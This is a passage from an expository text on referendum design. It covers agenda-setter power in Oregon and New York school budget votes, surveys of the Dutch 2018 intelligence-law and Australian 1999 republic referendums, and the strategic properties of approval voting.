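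The second coefficient fits the theory less well. If the largest budget that can pass is 2m − q, a higher fallback should lead to a smaller proposal. Ladha and colleagues found the opposite above the threshold, where a fallback 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal about 1.8 percent higher. By their estimates, a district with a fallback of about $430 would propose as much as one with a fallback just below $211. This does not refute Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 model, which accounts for uncertain turnout and allows the relationship to run in either direction. Another possible explanation is that districts could ask voters for a larger tax base, so places that valued schools highly may have ended up with both higher fallbacks and higher budgets. The 1971 data support the claim that officials got more when voters feared the schools would close, but they don't show that each dollar taken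 off the fallback added a dollar to the budget.

The 14.3 percent figure comes from comparing two groups of districts. Those just above the threshold may also have been spending more than the median voter wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how far budgets exceeded that amount.

The vote totals are a separate check. A proposer who asks for as much as she can get should win narrowly, while one who offers the median voter's favourite should win easily. In the town of 100 voters, P beats the fallback by 53 to 47, and M would beat it by 65 to 35. The average yes vote in Oregon's first round was 53.5 percent. Ladha and colleagues estimate that a proposal $50 per pupil too high would have reduced this to 44.6 percent, so officials had little room for error, and their typical error was only about $40.

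### The money voters overlooked

Each district received a fixed sum of state aid per pupil, however much it spent. Ladha and colleagues estimated the share of this aid that voters overlooked, where 0 means they knew about all of it and 1 means they acted as if it did not exist. The estimate was 0.975, with a standard error of 0.202. A dollar of aid therefore led to about a dollar of extra spending and no cut in local taxes. This raised the average district's proposed budget by about 30 percent, twice the effect of the closure threat.

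The two effects are connected because aid was part of the fallback. Aid averaged $229, above the $211 threshold, so voters who counted it would have thought almost no district was at risk. But schools did close, and $211 can hardly have been the true cost of opening one. The threshold makes more sense as the amount of visible local money below which voters thought a closure was likely.

The researchers inferred this ignorance from spending and did not ask voters what they knew. Later work casts doubt on that inference. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. These districts also relied on inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. The earlier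 finding about fallbacks therefore held up in another decade, but the finding about aid did not.

### What a defeat changed

Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote, but all 111 had a budget by the fourth.

| Vote | Districts voting | Passed | Average yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | 53.5% |
| Second | 42 | 25 | 51.8% |
| Third | 17 | 13 | 50.8% |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | – |

Voters who rejected the first budget were seldom offered a much smaller one. Sixteen of the 42 districts resubmitted the same budget, and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 made cuts, but only ten cut more than 2 percent. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per pupil between the first and second votes, and by another $4 between the second and third.

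Romer and Rosenthal had predicted that officials would start with a high proposal and make each later one lower. Ladha and colleagues found no such pattern. They also tested whether officials learned from a defeat, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means correcting the whole apparent error. The estimate was 0.22 with an equally large standard error, so it is compatible with no learning. With only 42 defeats to study, the researchers could easily have missed a modest amount of learning.

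If the budgets barely changed between votes, the results must have changed because different people voted or because some voters changed their minds. In a larger sample of Oregon districts, Romer and Rosenthal found that turnout was higher at the vote that passed the budget than at the first one. The economist Daniel Rubinfeld reported a similar case from Michigan in 1977, where a budget lost and then passed unchanged. The main difference was that more women with school-age children voted the second time. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, so some voters may also have changed their minds as school closure came nearer.

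This weakens the case for voting no in the hope of a better offer. The models of repeated offers assume that the proposer learns something about what voters want from a refusal. In Oregon, the budget's supporters also took notice of a refusal, and officials who expected them to turn out next time had little reason to make concessions.

Voters' power to reject a budget may still have mattered. If a proposal $50 too high was likely to lose, officials had a reason to keep their first proposals down. The changes they made after a defeat don't measure how much the fear of defeat had already lowered those first proposals.

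Voting no may work better when voters can tolerate the fallback. In Saginaw Township, Michigan, voters turned down a school borrowing plan, and the district returned with a request for $169 million, which lost by 62 percent to 38. In May 2026 the district asked for $94.2 million and lost again, by 58 to 42, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The existing school buildings were still there after each defeat, like the old bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's example. The last request was 44 percent smaller than the one before it, a far larger cut than was typical in Oregon in 1971, though one district is weak evidence.

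### Taking closure off the table

After a series of school closures, the legislature proposed a "safety net", which Education Week (1988) called a stopgap. Voters approved it in May 1987 with 55.5 percent in favour. According to Linhares, it let a district levy the higher of its tax base and the last levy its voters had approved.

Corcoran and colleagues found that this change sharply limited the proposer's threat, and they used it to test the setter model again. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. A change in the law is better evidence than a comparison of districts in a single year, because the fallback rises while the districts and most of their voters stay the same. But the law changed for the whole state at once, so the effect of anything else that altered Oregon's school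 budgets in those years, such as the economy, could be mistaken for an effect of the safety net.

Voters certainly became more willing to reject budgets once the safety net existed. By late September 1987, 37 of 304 districts, or about one in eight, were operating on it, with about 65,000 pupils between them. By May 1989 there were 48. In 1971, none of the 111 districts in the earlier study had ended up on the old fallback. There were nine closures in the eleven years before the safety net, but they are not an exact comparison, since a district could sometimes keep its schools open on the old fallback.

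Voters did not always like the resulting budget. In Hillsboro, where the school year had begun without buses, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports. In La Grande, students walked out after a defeat that ended all after-school activities. Hillsboro's schools stayed open, but parents there complained of "blackmail," so removing the threat of closure did not stop them from feeling held hostage.

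The design of the safety net was part of the problem. Gresham and Oregon City had used supplementary funds to reduce their levies the year before, and the safety net then limited them to the lower amount. Such a rule gives officials a reason never to lower a levy, even when they don't need the money.

The safety net also protected districts less over time, because it stayed fixed in dollars while costs rose. By 1989 Josephine County's district had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier. It had laid off 65 employees and had no music, art or physical education teachers. Mathis reports that state officials put it and seven other districts in a new category, "All Options Exhausted". For districts like these, another budget defeat was again becoming a serious threat.

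That month Oregonians voted on Measure 1, which would have given the 100 districts without a tax base an up-to-date one. The Josephine County district expected to cut another $1.9 million from its two-year budget of $22 million if the measure failed, and $133,000 if it passed. Nearly 59 percent of the state's voters rejected it. Most of them lived in districts that already had a tax base, so they did not face the bad fallback themselves.

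The safety-net period was short. In 1990 the state held an advisory vote on school finance using an approval ballot. That November, voters adopted Measure 5, which capped property taxes and required the state to replace the schools' lost revenue for five years. By 1995–96 almost every area had reached the cap for schools, so a larger levy could no longer raise more money there.

### New York's milder fallback

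In New York, a district whose budget failed could always keep its schools open by adopting a "contingency" budget, which covered teachers' salaries and other ordinary expenses, although the district might have to give up sports between schools. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76. Of these, 142 lost their first vote, and 60 (11 percent) eventually went on contingency, which is close to Oregon's figure in the first autumn of the safety net. Romer and colleagues found no important difference in spending between districts on contingency and the rest.

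The size of a district made a large difference to the vote:

| Pupils in district | Districts | Average yes vote, first budget |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% |

Romer and colleagues concluded that size mattered mainly because people in large districts disagree more about what they want, which makes votes closer. Closer votes in large districts would also fit a difference in what officials proposed, with those in small districts offering something near the median voter's favourite and those in large ones asking for as much as they could get. Romer and colleagues also estimated that a district with 10,000 pupils would spend 9.6 percent more per pupil than a similar one with 1,000. More ambitious officials could explain that gap, but so could different costs.

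Voters may approve a budget even when the fallback is mild. In New Jersey, where municipal governing bodies trimmed the school budgets that voters rejected, voters still approved most budgets in most years, NBC Philadelphia reported. They rejected most budgets only in a year when Governor Chris Christie urged people to vote no in districts whose teachers' unions had resisted concessions. Counting defeats is a poor way to measure a proposer's power, since voters may approve a budget because they fear the fallback, like the budget, or have been given no reason to object.

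### Proposers in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning preferences to the participants, usually through cash payments that depend on which option wins. The experimenter then knows what the majority wants and how much a proposer could get in theory.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the economist William Niskanen's assumption that a government agency with sole control of the agenda could get whatever it liked best among the options that a majority preferred to the status quo. In their experiments, sole control let the proposer bargain with the voters but not impose her favourite. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, tested expertise and agenda control separately, and found that agenda control alone could move a committee away from the majority's choice. Together, the experiments suggest that agenda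 control gives a proposer real power, but less than Niskanen assumed.

One reason may be that an offer of 2m − q leaves the median voter no better off than a defeat would. A voter who resents the offer even slightly will refuse it. A proposer who expects this has to offer the voter something better, so 2m − q becomes an upper limit on what the proposer can get. Rosenthal later acknowledged that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

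Resentment may work differently in a real referendum than in a small committee. A committee member can block an offer and see the proposer respond, whereas a voter in a school district has almost no chance of deciding the result. Voters can therefore protest with little risk of changing the outcome, but bargaining is hard because thousands of people cannot easily agree on what they would accept. The Oregon officials who resubmitted failed budgets unchanged do not seem to have been bargaining with voters.

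Competition between proposers is not an easy remedy either. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) let more than one bureau make proposals to committees of three and found that adding a second bureau was not enough alone. Two proposers who both want a large budget have little reason to offer voters a moderate one.

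## What do yes and no totals hide about what voters want?

The totals of a referendum show only how many people chose each option. The surest way to learn what else voters would have accepted is to ask them. In *Voting beyond vetoing*, Wagenaar (2021) did this for a 2018 Dutch referendum. The study, first published as the article *Beyond for or against?* (2019), found that fewer than half the voters on each side voted for the option they liked best.

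### Two missing versions of a Dutch law

In 2017 the Dutch parliament passed a new Intelligence and Security Services Act to replace the 2002 one, widening the services' powers to collect data. Opponents collected the 300,000 signatures then needed to force a referendum on it. The citizens who started the campaign agreed that the 2002 act was out of date, but they thought the new act's privacy safeguards were inadequate. The ballot gave them no way to ask for better ones.

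On 21 March 2018, 46.5 percent voted for the act, 49.4 percent voted against it and 4.0 percent cast a blank vote. Dutch law counts blank votes as valid, so neither side had a majority, and the electoral commission declared the act rejected because the no side was larger. The result was advisory. Parliament had to pass a further bill, which could either repeal the act or confirm it.

In the five days before the vote, Wagenaar put four options to a panel chosen to represent the Dutch population, and 1,671 eligible voters answered:

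- the 2017 act as passed;
- a lightly amended act, with stricter rules on storing and sharing data;
- a stricter amended act, with those rules and stronger independent oversight as well;
- no new act, which would leave the 2002 act in force.

Respondents ranked all four. In a separate question, they marked every option they would accept. The table shows their first choices.

| First choice | All respondents | Yes voters | No voters |
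|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 act | 27% | 47% | 8% |
| Lightly amended act | 11% | 13% | 5% |
| Stricter amended act | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| 2002 act | 26% | 12% | 49% |

Overall, 46.6 percent put one of the two amended acts first, and these people split almost evenly between yes and no. Only 47 percent of yes voters and 49 percent of no voters voted for their first choice. Some answers are odd. For example, 12 percent of yes voters liked the 2002 act best. Wagenaar could not tell whether these people were confused, careless or voting strategically, but leaving out the inconsistent answers barely changed the overall figures.

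People seem to have voted on whether they found the 2017 act acceptable. When respondents could mark several options, 45 percent accepted the act, close to the 46.5 percent who voted for it in the referendum. Of those who intended to vote no, 92 percent did not accept it.

The no vote is harder to interpret. In the rankings, 1,013 respondents, or 61 percent, put the 2002 act last, so at least that many preferred the 2017 act to it. Yet the 2017 act lost. One possible reason is that the survey included people who did not intend to vote. Another is that a no vote did not clearly mean keeping the 2002 act. The referendum was advisory, so voters could hope that a defeat would lead to amendments, and the government did respond with six more policy rules for the new act. In a national survey after the vote, which Wagenaar cites, 46.8 percent of no voters agreed that the law needed updating.

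A yes/no question may also change how people vote. In a separate experiment on the Dutch speed limit of 130 km/h, Wagenaar found that people given a yes/no question were more inclined to keep the existing limit than people who could choose among several alternatives. The no side in a referendum may therefore include people who would have supported a different change.

### One winner under every count

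Wagenaar used the survey answers to work out which option would have won under several voting methods. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings, while Coombs' method removes the one with the most last-place rankings. A Borda count gives points by rank, and its percentages below are shares of the highest possible score.

| Method | 2017 act | Lightly amended | Stricter amended | 2002 act |
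|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 27% | 11% | 35% | 26% |
| Instant-runoff, last round | 39% | removed | 61% | removed |
| Coombs' method, last round | 32% | 16% | 52% | removed |
| Borda count, all ranks | 47% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| Borda count, accepted options only | 37% | 39% | 53% | 25% |
| Approval | 45% | 56% | 69% | 34% |

The stricter amended act wins every count. The table corrects two figures for the 2017 act from Wagenaar's thesis. The thesis lists the 2017 act at 49 percent in the last instant-runoff round, but 646 of 1,671 votes is 39 percent. It also lists the act at 53 percent in the full Borda count, based on 549 first places, but the other counts have 459. With 459, the act gets 2,376 of 5,013 possible points, or 47 percent, and the order of the four options stays the same.

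The stricter amended act also won each one-to-one comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It beat the 2002 act by 1,197 to 474 and the lightly amended act by 1,006 to 665. Wagenaar reports that it received 974 votes in its comparison with the 2017 act, but the last round of the instant-runoff count, which compares the same two options, gives it 1,025. The Borda points also imply a figure close to 1,025. Either number is a clear majority. Unlike in Chile, where it was uncertain whether a compromise option existed, there clearly was one among these Dutch respondents, but it was missing from the official ballot.

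The middle options might have fared differently in a real campaign. Wagenaar wrote both, drawing on a public consultation and on objections raised in the campaign. Nobody had campaigned against them, and the intelligence services had not explained the possible drawbacks of the extra restrictions. The options always appeared in the same order, as they would on a real ballot, so their position may have influenced the answers. Survey respondents also tend to favour middle options, although this tendency is weaker when the options describe actual policies than when they amount to "no opinion".

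Too many respondents intended to vote, and too many intended to vote yes, so Wagenaar weighted the answers. Someone who planned to abstain counted 3.19 times and a yes voter 0.47 times, so one abstainer had almost seven times the influence of one yes voter. The totals for all respondents therefore depend heavily on a small group. The weights matter less for the figures of 47 and 49 percent, which describe people who intended to vote the same way.

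The study also does not test strategic voting. Wagenaar did not tell respondents how their ballots would be counted, so they had little reason to misreport their rankings. The six counts agree for one set of largely sincere answers, but in a real vote, a supporter of the 2017 act might have ranked the stricter version last to hurt its chances. Even with honest answers, different counting methods can produce different winners. Wagenaar cites Baker and Sinnott (2000), who used Irish opinion polls to simulate votes with four options and found that this sometimes happened when no option had a majority of first choices.

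### Republicans who helped to keep the Queen

On 6 November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her representative, the Governor-General, with a president approved by two thirds of the federal parliament. Polls had shown more support for a republic than for the monarchy through most of the decade, but the proposal lost by 54.9 percent to 45.1 and failed to win a majority in any of the six states. Voting was compulsory, so turnout was high, at 95.1 percent according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Key results*.

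Many republicans wanted the people to elect the president, but the ballot did not offer that option. A constitutional convention of 152 delegates had voted down the direct-election versions in early rounds, then recommended appointment by parliament by 73 votes to 57, with 22 abstentions. Prime Minister John Howard, who opposed a republic, put that version to the voters.

*Elite division and voter confusion* (Higley and McAllister, 2002) used a survey taken just after the referendum to compare people's votes with the system they would have chosen.

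| First choice | All | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Queen and Governor-General | 24% | 1% | 48% |

Only 39 percent of yes voters preferred the system they voted for, a smaller share than in the Netherlands. No voters were split almost evenly between monarchists and people who wanted an elected president. Green Left's *What does 'no' mean?* reported a similar result soon after the vote, citing a Newspoll survey in which 55 percent of no voters supported a republic.

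The survey contained almost as many yes voters as no voters, so it overstates support for the proposal. When the sample is adjusted to match the official result, direct election is the first choice of about 54 percent of voters, the monarchy of 27 percent and appointment by parliament of 19 percent. An option that a majority ranks first beats any other in a one-to-one vote, so an elected president would have been the Condorcet winner if these preferences had held.

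They might not have held through a campaign. Support for the republic fell steadily during most of 1999 as the two sides argued about it. An elected president would also have had critics among supporters of appointment, who warned that presidential elections would become party contests and might encourage presidents to challenge the prime minister. Australians had also approved only eight of the 44 constitutional changes put to them in the twentieth century.

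People who wanted an elected president argued publicly for both yes and no. *Green Left Weekly*, a socialist newspaper that wanted direct election, called for a yes vote in August 1999. Its *Republic yes, but not a 'safe and conservative' one* (1999) argued that a no vote would only help Howard keep the Queen. Phil Cleary, a former member of parliament, also wanted direct election but opposed the proposal. The AEC's *Your official Referendum pamphlet* (1999), which went to every voter, quoted him among the arguments against it: "That's why this republican will be voting no."

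The official no case appealed to people like Cleary. It told voters who wanted to elect the president to vote no because they would have no say under the proposed system. It also warned that the prime minister could dismiss a president immediately and without giving a reason, and that politicians who gained the power to appoint the president would never give it up. Republicans who believed the first warning might have voted no because they really preferred the Queen to an appointed president, while those who believed the second might have done so to keep the chance of a better republic later.

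The survey cannot separate these motives, because people named only their first choice. If republicans like Cleary really preferred the Queen to an appointed president, they ranked the middle option last on a line running from the monarchy through an appointed president to an elected one, so their preferences were not single-peaked. The majority's favourite was then a bigger change than the proposal, rather than a halfway point between the proposal and the fallback.

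About 27 of the no side's 54.9 percentage points came from supporters of direct election. Moving fewer than a fifth of them to yes would have produced a national majority, though not necessarily the required majorities in at least four states. *National identity, partisanship and populist protest* (Charnock 2001) found that these voters contributed as much to the defeat as the monarchists did.

Direct-election supporters who voted no probably had other concerns besides how the president would be chosen. Higley and McAllister found that republicans who voted no tended to trust government less and to know less about the constitution than other voters. Charnock found that protest, party loyalty and ideas about national identity also helped distinguish direct-election supporters who voted no from those who voted yes. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, suggested that some people may simply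 have wanted to humiliate the elites who supported the change. The 49 percent figure therefore shows how many no voters wanted an elected president, but not how many voted no for that reason.

People who voted no hoping for a better republic took a considerable risk. Higley and McAllister counted only one proposal that Australians had rejected and then passed at a later referendum, and they thought a new attempt at a republic was unlikely to succeed. Charnock was more optimistic and expected some form of direct election eventually.

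### Two readings of Chile's second no

Michelle Bachelet had wanted to replace Chile's constitution, but she publicly chose it over the 2023 draft, which she considered worse. Surveys provide less evidence of how many other voters did the same. The polling company Ipsos (2023) asked people why they voted against the draft. The most common reason was that the text removed or endangered existing rights (24 percent), followed by distrust of the council that wrote it (19 percent) and disagreement with articles on important subjects (17 percent).

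All three answers are objections to the draft. They fit Bachelet's position, but someone who liked the existing constitution could also have given any of them. Unlike the Dutch and Australian surveys, these answers do not show what the no voters would have chosen from a longer list, so we cannot tell from them how many considered the old constitution a lesser evil.

Politicians nevertheless drew broad conclusions from the result. Primicias' *Chile* quotes Javier Macaya, a conservative politician, as saying that Chileans "do not want a constitutional change". Peoples Dispatch reported that President Gabriel Boric said the process had failed to meet hopes for a constitution written for everyone. In his reading, voters had rejected a particular attempt at change rather than change itself.

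The two referendums give Macaya some support. Voters kept the existing constitution over a left-leaning draft in 2022, and later over a second draft written by a different council. International IDEA's *Chile* (2023) reports that right-wing and far-right members held the majority on that council. But the two defeats do not show how voters would have judged a text between the two drafts. Boric's reading is also open to doubt, because the hopes he described may have belonged to a minority, or to people who could never have agreed on one text.

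In Chile's December 2023 constitutional plebiscite, voters could refuse both options by casting a blank or spoiled ballot. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Servel oficializa cifras preliminares del plebiscito constitucional y destaca participacion ciudadana* (2023) reports that 1.31 percent of ballots were blank and 3.69 percent were spoiled, or one in twenty altogether. This is a poor measure of how many people disliked both the existing and the proposed constitution, because people who disliked both could still vote for the one they disliked less, as former president Michelle Bachelet did by voting no.

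### When a reluctant vote looks like support

*Green Left Weekly* supported a yes vote but warned that a plain yes could look like an endorsement of the cautious republic on offer. It advised readers to write "elected by the people" on the ballot as well, which would still count as long as the yes was clear. The idea came from a 1981 referendum in Tasmania on where to build a dam, in which tens of thousands of voters wrote "No dams" on their ballots.

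The philosopher Daniel Wodak generalizes this worry in *The Expressive Case against Plurality Rule* (2019), which discusses elections where each voter marks one candidate. He imagines a school with 100 students. Forty-five support Eric, an extreme racist, 33 support Morris, a more moderate racist, and 22 support Bayard, an anti-racist who has no chance of winning. Bayard's supporters can stop Eric only by voting for Morris. If they do, commentators can point to their votes as evidence that they want moderately racist policies.

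Wodak argues that a vote has a public meaning that the voter does not control. Someone who signs a petition against a university's vice-chancellor to impress colleagues has still endorsed it. Voters have even less chance to explain themselves, because ballots are secret and officials report them only as totals. A vote for a lesser evil therefore misinforms the public about what people want, and politicians have a reason to exploit that misinformation. Since nobody can easily change how people interpret votes, Wodak proposes changing the ballot, preferably to let voters rank the candidates.

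One objection is that everyone knows some people vote reluctantly. Wodak replies that everyone also knows some people make promises they do not intend to keep, yet a promise still commits the person who makes it. This is a good answer about what a vote means, but it is less convincing about whether the public is misled, since people who know that insincere votes are common can allow for them.

Wodak's real example is the 2016 American presidential election. In polls, between 20 and 25 percent of Barack Obama's white voters expressed unfavourable attitudes towards interracial dating. Yet some commentators argued that white voters who moved from Obama to Donald Trump could not be racist because they had once voted for Obama. The example shows that a vote is weak evidence of a person's attitudes. But someone can disapprove of interracial dating and still like a candidate's economic policies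 best, so it doesn't show that these voters considered Obama a lesser evil.

The argument needs some adjustment for referendums, where a voter's first choice may not be on the ballot. A supporter of Bayard can vote for Bayard and accept a greater risk that Eric wins, but an Australian who wanted an elected president could not vote for one. That voter's yes could be mistaken for support for appointment by parliament, or their no for support for the Queen. The wording made the first mistake easier, because the ballot asked, "Do you approve this proposed alteration?" A person who disliked the alteration but disliked the monarchy more had to write yes.

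The total of no votes is especially easy to misread because people who disagree with one another can all vote no. Wagenaar quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who made this point in 1917: "The most conflicting reasons can give rise to a 'no'". Some voters may think a proposal goes too far and others that it does not go far enough. If they defeat it together, the government can move in either direction and claim to be following the voters.

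Surveys can correct a misreading of the result. Within weeks of the Australian vote, the Newspoll figures showed that most no voters were not monarchists. But a survey has no legal force, and a politician who benefits from the simpler interpretation can ignore it.

### What a two-option ballot does well

A yes/no total still accurately shows whether more voters choose the proposal or its rejection, and sometimes that is all a government needs to know. Australia's 1999 referendum settled whether the constitution would change as proposed, though it didn't show what kind of republic people wanted.

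Two options are also easier for voters, who have only one proposal to study and no new voting method to learn. Wagenaar's respondents rated the questions about four options at 2.9 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and 49 percent said they would prefer a referendum with more detailed options, while 26 percent disagreed. However, Wagenaar had no comparable rating for the yes/no question. The decision can also be difficult even when the ballot is simple. Only about half of Australian voters understood how the Governor-General was chosen, which they needed to know to judge whether the proposed method was better.

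The simplicity of a yes/no vote also helps officials. Someone must write the proposal, but nobody has to choose which alternatives to list beside it. Nobody can change the result by choosing a different counting method either, because the usual methods all produce the same winner when there are only two options.

Unless a yes/no vote is tied, one side gets more than half of the yes and no votes. With three options, there may be no majority. In Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, the leading option received only 39.1 percent, and the result caused confusion and conflict. Even with two options, counting blank votes can leave the winner without a majority, as it did in the Netherlands. In Chile, the no side still had a majority, 53 percent, with blank and spoiled ballots included in the total.

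A majority between two options can give the winner more authority than a compromise would have. The legal scholar Edward Foley, whom Wodak discusses, considers a compromise candidate whom voters on each side prefer to the other side's candidate, but who is the first choice of fewer than 10 percent. Foley would rather make voters choose between the two leading candidates than let the compromise candidate win, and Wodak agrees. Similarly, a policy chosen by referendum that hardly anyone actively wants might have few defenders if it ran into trouble.

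This objection has some force against the lightly amended Dutch act, which 56 percent of respondents accepted but only 11 percent put first. It has much less force against the stricter version, which more respondents put first than any other option, and none against an elected Australian president, which a majority of the survey's respondents liked best. In both countries, the official ballot left out the option that had the most first choices.

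The mandate from a yes/no vote is also only as clear as the two options. In 2016, a majority of British voters chose to leave the European Union, which gave the government a mandate to leave but didn't settle whether Britain should keep close ties, almost none, or something in between. A detailed proposal makes the meaning of a yes vote clear, but a no vote remains unclear unless voters know what will happen if the proposal is defeated.

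Wagenaar accepts that a yes/no vote is enough for some subjects, such as whether to drive on the left or the right, whether to have a monarchy or a republic, and whether to accept a treaty that nobody can amend. The Australian vote makes the second example doubtful, because people who agreed on a republic disagreed about how to choose its president. The treaty is a better example, provided it really is closed to amendment. Many voters may still want different terms, but adding those terms to the ballot would offer them something their government could not deliver.

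## What changes when voters can approve several options?

On an approval ballot, voters mark every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. A mark for a favourite counts the same as a mark for an option the voter barely accepts. In the town of 100 voters, the ballot would list the high budget P, the compromise M and the fallback F. A low spender could mark F alone, or both F and M.

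With three options, a voter can fill in the ballot in eight ways, including leaving it blank and marking every box. In *Approval Voting* (1978), Brams and Fishburn rule out a ballot if some other ballot is at least as good for the voter however everyone else votes, and better in at least one case. Unless the voter is indifferent between all the options, the remaining ballots are those that approve every favourite and leave out every least-liked option. A low spender who ranks F first, M second and P last therefore has two sensible ballots, F alone or F and M.

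If this voter adds a mark for F to any ballot that leaves it out, and changes nothing else, F gains a vote and the other totals stay the same. The result either stays as it was or shifts towards F, so the voter cannot lose by adding the mark. By the same argument, a mark for P can only help the option this voter likes least.

An approval ballot removes one of the unpleasant choices that a single-mark ballot forces on voters. With a single mark, 16 of the 35 low spenders had to abandon F to elect M. With approval, they can mark both, so F keeps all 35 of its votes. They still have to decide how far down their order of preference to approve.

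### The same voters, three possible winners

That decision can determine the result. In every row of the table below, the voters are sincere, meaning nobody approves an option while leaving out one they like better.

| Who approves a second choice | F | M | P | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35 | 25 | 40 | P |
| 16 of the 35 low spenders | 35 | 41 | 40 | M |
| Everyone | 47 | 100 | 53 | M |
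| Only the 25 voters who like M best | 47 | 25 | 53 | P |
| Only the 12 who like M best and prefer F to P | 47 | 25 | 40 | F |

The last row is the most awkward, because F would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other budgets. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, find more generally that the outcomes approval voting can produce include those of pairwise counts, points counts and several other systems. An approval ballot gives a compromise a chance to win, which the yes/no vote denied it, but the rule alone does not guarantee that it will.

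The problem disappears if voters see every option as either acceptable or unacceptable and do not care which option they get within each class. Brams and Fishburn prove that each voter then has exactly one sensible ballot and that a unique Condorcet winner always wins. No other system without rankings has both properties. But the town's voters do not think this way. Like most people in a hostage-style vote, they prefer the compromise to one evil but like it less than their own favourite.

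With four options, a voter's best ballot is also less certain to be sincere. Suppose she ranks them a, b, c, d and expects a to tie with b and c to tie with d, but doesn't know which pair will lead. She may do best to approve a and c but not b. Approving a elects her first choice if a and b lead, and approving c keeps out her last choice if c and d lead. The example depends on two exact ties, which are unlikely in a large electorate.

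Brams and Fishburn illustrate the possible benefit of approval voting with New York's 1970 election for the United States Senate. James Buckley, a conservative, won with 39 percent of the vote against two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger with 37 percent and Charles Goodell with 24. They cite an estimate that Goodell, who finished last, would have won under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 for each of the others, because some supporters of both Buckley and Ottinger would have approved him too. The estimate is weak evidence about this particular election, however, because the lead is only four points and voters never cast approval ballots.

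### Laslier's rule for where to stop

The political scientist Richard Niemi complained in 1984 that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, accepts that voters will do so and asks what happens when they do it well. The answer is a rule simple enough to use in a polling booth:

- Approve every option you prefer to the expected leader.
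- Approve the leader only if you prefer it to the expected runner-up.
- Approve nothing else.

The rule follows from the rarity of ties. One vote can change the result only if the top options are tied or one vote apart. In a large electorate, a trailing option is far more likely to tie for first place with the leader than with any other option, so the voter should decide whether to approve it by comparing it with the leader. The leader is most likely to tie with the runner-up, so the voter should compare the leader with the runner-up.

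Suppose a poll of first choices in the town shows P ahead and F second. The 35 low spenders prefer both F and M to P, so they approve both. The 12 centre voters who prefer F to P do the same. The other 13 centre voters approve M, and also P because they prefer it to F. The 40 high spenders approve only P. M wins with 60 approvals, followed by P with 53 and F with 47.

A second poll would show M ahead and P second, and some voters would change their ballots. The 25 centre voters approve only M. The high spenders still approve only P. The low spenders approve F, which they prefer to the new leader, and also M, which they prefer to P. M gets 60, P gets 40 and F gets 35. A third poll would show the same order, so nobody would have a reason to change again. M takes the lead after the first poll whichever option starts in front.

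Laslier proves a general version. In an equilibrium, voters expect certain scores, respond to them as well as they can, and produce the scores they expected. The winner in any equilibrium without ties is a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest rival, there is exactly one equilibrium without ties. Voters' best ballots are sincere, even with four or more options.

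The proof assumes a large electorate in which no voter is indifferent between any two options. It also assumes that voters care only about which option wins, not about sending a message, and that they agree about which option is leading and which is second. Finally, each mark has a small chance of going unrecorded, independently of every other mark, which makes close results possible in the model. Laslier calls this the "Florida tremble", after the American presidential election of 2000.

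The shared expectation is the hardest condition to meet in a referendum. Voters choosing between parties usually know from past elections which parties are strong, but a town voting for the first time on three budgets may have no polls. Real polling errors are also not independent, because a pollster who misses low spenders in one street probably misses them in the next. Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that voters will reach one. Laslier mentions an earlier example by Brams and Fishburn in which repeated polls keep changing the result even though a Condorcet winner exists.

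Approval voting cannot create a Condorcet winner where none exists. In the earlier example of the three bridges, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one leads the polls, so voters who follow the rule will overturn every predicted result.

### Can approving a compromise defeat your favourite?

Approving a second candidate can help defeat a voter's favourite. FairVote, an American group that favours instant-runoff voting, considers this flaw fatal. Its paper *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) gives an example with ten voters. Seven like Jill best, three like Jack best, and none like Harry best. Five of Jill's supporters can tolerate Jack but dislike Harry, so they approve both Jill and Jack. Jack's three supporters could tolerate Jill but approve only Jack. Jack wins by eight approvals to seven, although 70 percent of the voters preferred Jill to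 everyone else.

Approval voting lacks a guarantee that voting theorists call "later-no-harm", which means that supporting a second choice never hurts the first. FairVote argues that campaigners will notice this flaw and tell their supporters to mark one name, and that voters who approve several candidates will lose to those who mark only one. It cites a ranking by the economist Nicolaus Tideman that put approval voting last of 25 systems for resistance to strategy. Brams and Fishburn call approval voting the most strategy-proof system, but they compare it only with other systems that don't ask voters to rank candidates, so their claim doesn't contradict Tideman's ranking.

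Jill's five supporters made a mistake that Laslier's rule would have prevented. Jill was the likely winner and Jack her only serious rival, so they had no reason to approve Jack. They did so to guard against Harry, who had no supporters. The town's low spenders, by contrast, face a real threat. P leads on first choices, and M is the only budget that can beat it with their help.

Approving a second choice also limits the harm a voter can do to herself, because an extra mark for M can only move the result towards M. A low spender who adds it may stop P from winning. She risks making M win when F would have won without it, but she cannot turn a win for F or M into a win for P.

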